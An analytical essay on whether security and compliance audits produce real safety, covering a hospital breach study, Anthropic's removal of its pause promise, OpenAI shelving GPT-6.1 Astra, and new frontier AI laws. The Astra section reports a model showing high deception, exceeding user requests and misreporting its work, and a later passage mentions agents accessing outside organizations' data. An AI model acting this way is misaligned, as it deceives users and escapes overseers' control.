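Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to measure how security controls adopted for show harm an organization. They followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, during which their sample grew from 3,998 to 5,882, or about 80% of the country's total. For each year, they counted how many of ten security tools, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, each hospital had, and matched the hospitals to 938 publicly reported data breaches.

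Nobody had recorded whether staff used the tools properly, so Angst and colleagues had to infer it. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how the likelihood of a breach changed over the years. The group whose risk rose steeply contained more small, old, for-profit and religious hospitals, and more members of small hospital chains. Teaching hospitals and early adopters of new technology were more often in the other group. Most of this fit the theory about who adopts controls for show, so Angst and colleagues called the first group "symbolic" adopters and the second "substantive" adopters.

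In the model, having one more tool changed the logarithm of the odds of a breach in each group by *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the number of years since 2005.

| | *a* (effect in 2005) | *b* (yearly change) | Effect in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic adopters | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Substantive adopters | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Only the 0.38 and the 0.06 were statistically significant. Angst and colleagues concluded that tools harmed symbolic adopters more over time, while substantive adopters' risk stayed fairly steady. But in the 2013 estimates in the last column, an extra tool still went with a larger increase in the odds of a breach among substantive adopters (about 72%) than among symbolic adopters (about 43%). Angst and colleagues suggest that well-equipped hospitals may attract hackers. Such hospitals may also be better at noticing breaches.

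The groups differed far more. For hospitals with an average number of tools, the estimated chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher among symbolic adopters. Only 121 hospitals reported a breach that year, so if the model is right, the symbolic group can't have been much more than 5% of the total. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the model used breaches to form the groups.

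So the study modestly supports the idea that buying security tools isn't enough, and more weakly supports the explanation that some hospitals bought them for show. Angst and colleagues also cite a 2006 study in which Daniel Levin found that hospitals were more likely to adopt quality programmes in earnest when an accreditation body actively inspected them and enforced its rules.

Labs resemble hospitals in that both hold sensitive data and must satisfy outsiders who can't see what goes on inside. But the frontier labs are young, rich, technically skilled and constantly in the news, and in the hospital research these traits are associated with real adoption. Their commercial motives suggest the opposite. There are also far too few labs for the same kind of statistical analysis, and severe AI harms, unlike stolen patient records, are too rare to count.

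The hospital study also tests only whether security tools do their intended job of protecting patient data. Diversion would mean that a lab did its security work well but neglected something else, such as alignment tests. A hospital might likewise have excellent encryption but too few nurses, and Angst and colleagues did not look for that.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was part of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

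In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company alone.

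Competition also played a part. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had taken a similar position in April 2025, when it wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025).

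Anthropic didn't mention business customers in its explanation. They may still have mattered, because a lab that paused would be selling an older model to banks that could get a newer one elsewhere. But a lab with no business customers would also worry about falling behind, since much of the competition between labs is for researchers, investors and influence over how the technology develops. Nothing links the decision to customers' demands in contracts or security questionnaires.

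The certificates made no difference either. Anthropic was certified under ISO 42001 before and after the change, and the standard doesn't require a company to promise a pause.

Anthropic replaced the promise with measures that look more like ordinary compliance. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by employees or AI systems. Power might have recognized the pattern, in which procedures for documenting a company's conduct replace a commitment about that conduct.

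That may be too cynical. The outside reviewers are supposed to see all or nearly all of the report and judge Anthropic's reasoning, not just its procedures. A promise that Anthropic no longer expected to keep would also have been misleading. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and now expected some effort from it but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

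The policy has also become harder to audit. Anthropic lists three more versions between April and the end of May 2026, so a reviewer checking the first half of the year would have to apply five versions to different weeks. Anthropic publishes comparisons for the later versions, so outsiders can at least see what changed in those.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI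 had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, in October.

OpenAI's managers evidently didn't think good compliance certificates made the model safe enough, which is the clearest evidence that they don't confuse compliance with safety.

Commercial pressure mostly favoured a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason for caution as well.

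Business customers could also have had reasons to want the model held back. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its records needs the agent to stay within its permissions and report honestly what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly at almost exactly these two things. If large customers had seen the test results, many would probably have asked OpenAI to wait. There is no sign that any of them did, and Jain didn't give their interests as a reason. Still, a careful customer and a safety researcher could easily agree on this severe-risk decision. They would be less likely to agree about a model that was obedient and honest but very good at designing viruses.

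Jain also said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Customers have little reason to care about a model they can't buy, but an unreleased model can still do damage. Jackson criticizes OpenAI for repeatedly failing to secure its models internally, which led to agents attacking outside organizations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Customers' contracts and audits apply mostly to public release.

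OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the final say on releases, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The committee's role in this decision is unclear. OpenAI said it would keep working from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI hopes these documents will become "safety cases", structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, like those that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. A safety researcher can therefore want a good deal of documentation, though OpenAI took its model from industries where failures kill people, not from cloud computing.

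### Safety frameworks become legal documents

Labs could write their own frontier safety frameworks and change them whenever they liked until California's SB 53 limited that freedom on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Secure Privacy, which sells privacy compliance software.

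Other governments have followed. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report an incident. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits. Reuters reported on the White House's deadlines in early December.

| Rule | Start | Main duties for the largest developers |
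|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Legal duties began August 2025 | Written safety and security framework; risk report on each of the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
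| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Published framework; independent audits every year from 2028 |

The European code and the White House Accord are both voluntary. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to the Accord's year-end deadline.

GovAI notes that the Californian, New York and European rules built on the companies' own safety frameworks. Labs wrote policies because they were worried about severe risks, and legislators then made such policies compulsory. The cloud providers had no obvious part in this, so the law is a strong alternative explanation for any compliance culture that now surrounds frontier safety. It can't explain the labs' SOC 2 reports, which came years before these laws.

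Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to California's frontier AI law by writing a second framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) said the company's new Frontier Compliance Framework would satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) did the same on 28 May, keeping its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

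This separation gives lawyers a stable text to defend and lets researchers change the voluntary policy as they learn, but it leaves the more ambitious promises without legal force. In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, partly because of competition, it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy and had little legal protection. Anthropic didn't contradict itself, because it had been talking about commitments to transparency and it dropped the promise openly.

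OpenAI's legal framework treats safety policy as a compliance matter. The legal department oversees changes, which the chief compliance officer, general counsel, and heads of safety may propose. Important changes go to the board's safety committee, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year. If it finds that it hasn't followed the European code, it must write a plan to fix that. These procedures would be familiar to a hospital's compliance officer, but here they cover incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

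Rules like these can lead labs to adopt real controls or just to produce more documents for show. METR (2025) has published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European code, with suggested wording and blanks to fill in. METR says the sample isn't necessarily ideal. A lab could use it to check for omissions in its own framework, or could quickly fill in the blanks without adopting the controls. Only someone who inspects the lab could tell which it had done, and Levin's hospital findings suggest that inspection with enforcement makes a difference.

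The laws themselves may also divert attention from frontier safety. Safety researchers have to supply much of the content for these frameworks and model reports, whereas SOC 2 auditors seldom need to talk to them. From 2026, safety researchers' paperwork probably comes more from California and EU law than from selling through clouds such as Azure.

### Do audit skills from cloud sales help?

A lab that has been through several SOC 2 audits can use the same record-keeping habits to comply with the new laws. OpenAI says its approach to severe risks draws on ISO 42001, METR's ideas and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Its staff had presumably worked with ISO 42001 before they wrote the document describing that approach, so some of the compliance work may also have helped with frontier safety.

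Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. By then OpenAI had been through years of security audits, and one would expect an experienced compliance department to report incidents on time. Auditors check for a response plan, but someone still has to decide that an AI agent's behaviour counts as an incident and that an organization that isn't a customer needs to know.

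Audit experience is less useful for deciding how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Judging whether those tests were good enough requires knowledge of biology, which audit experience doesn't provide.

Customers may start asking about such tests too. Secure Privacy notes that SB 53 places no direct duty on businesses that only buy AI tools, but gives them a standard for judging vendors. A bank could use its security questionnaire to request a lab's framework and latest incident reports. These requests would reach the lab through the same sales process as earlier requests for SOC 2 reports, but they would stem from legislation.

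The White House's timetable will show how useful the labs' experience with auditors is. The six companies had less than a month after the 3 December announcement to hire outside auditors, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January. A lab will find it easiest to hire the firm that already audits its products, even if that firm has never examined an alignment test.
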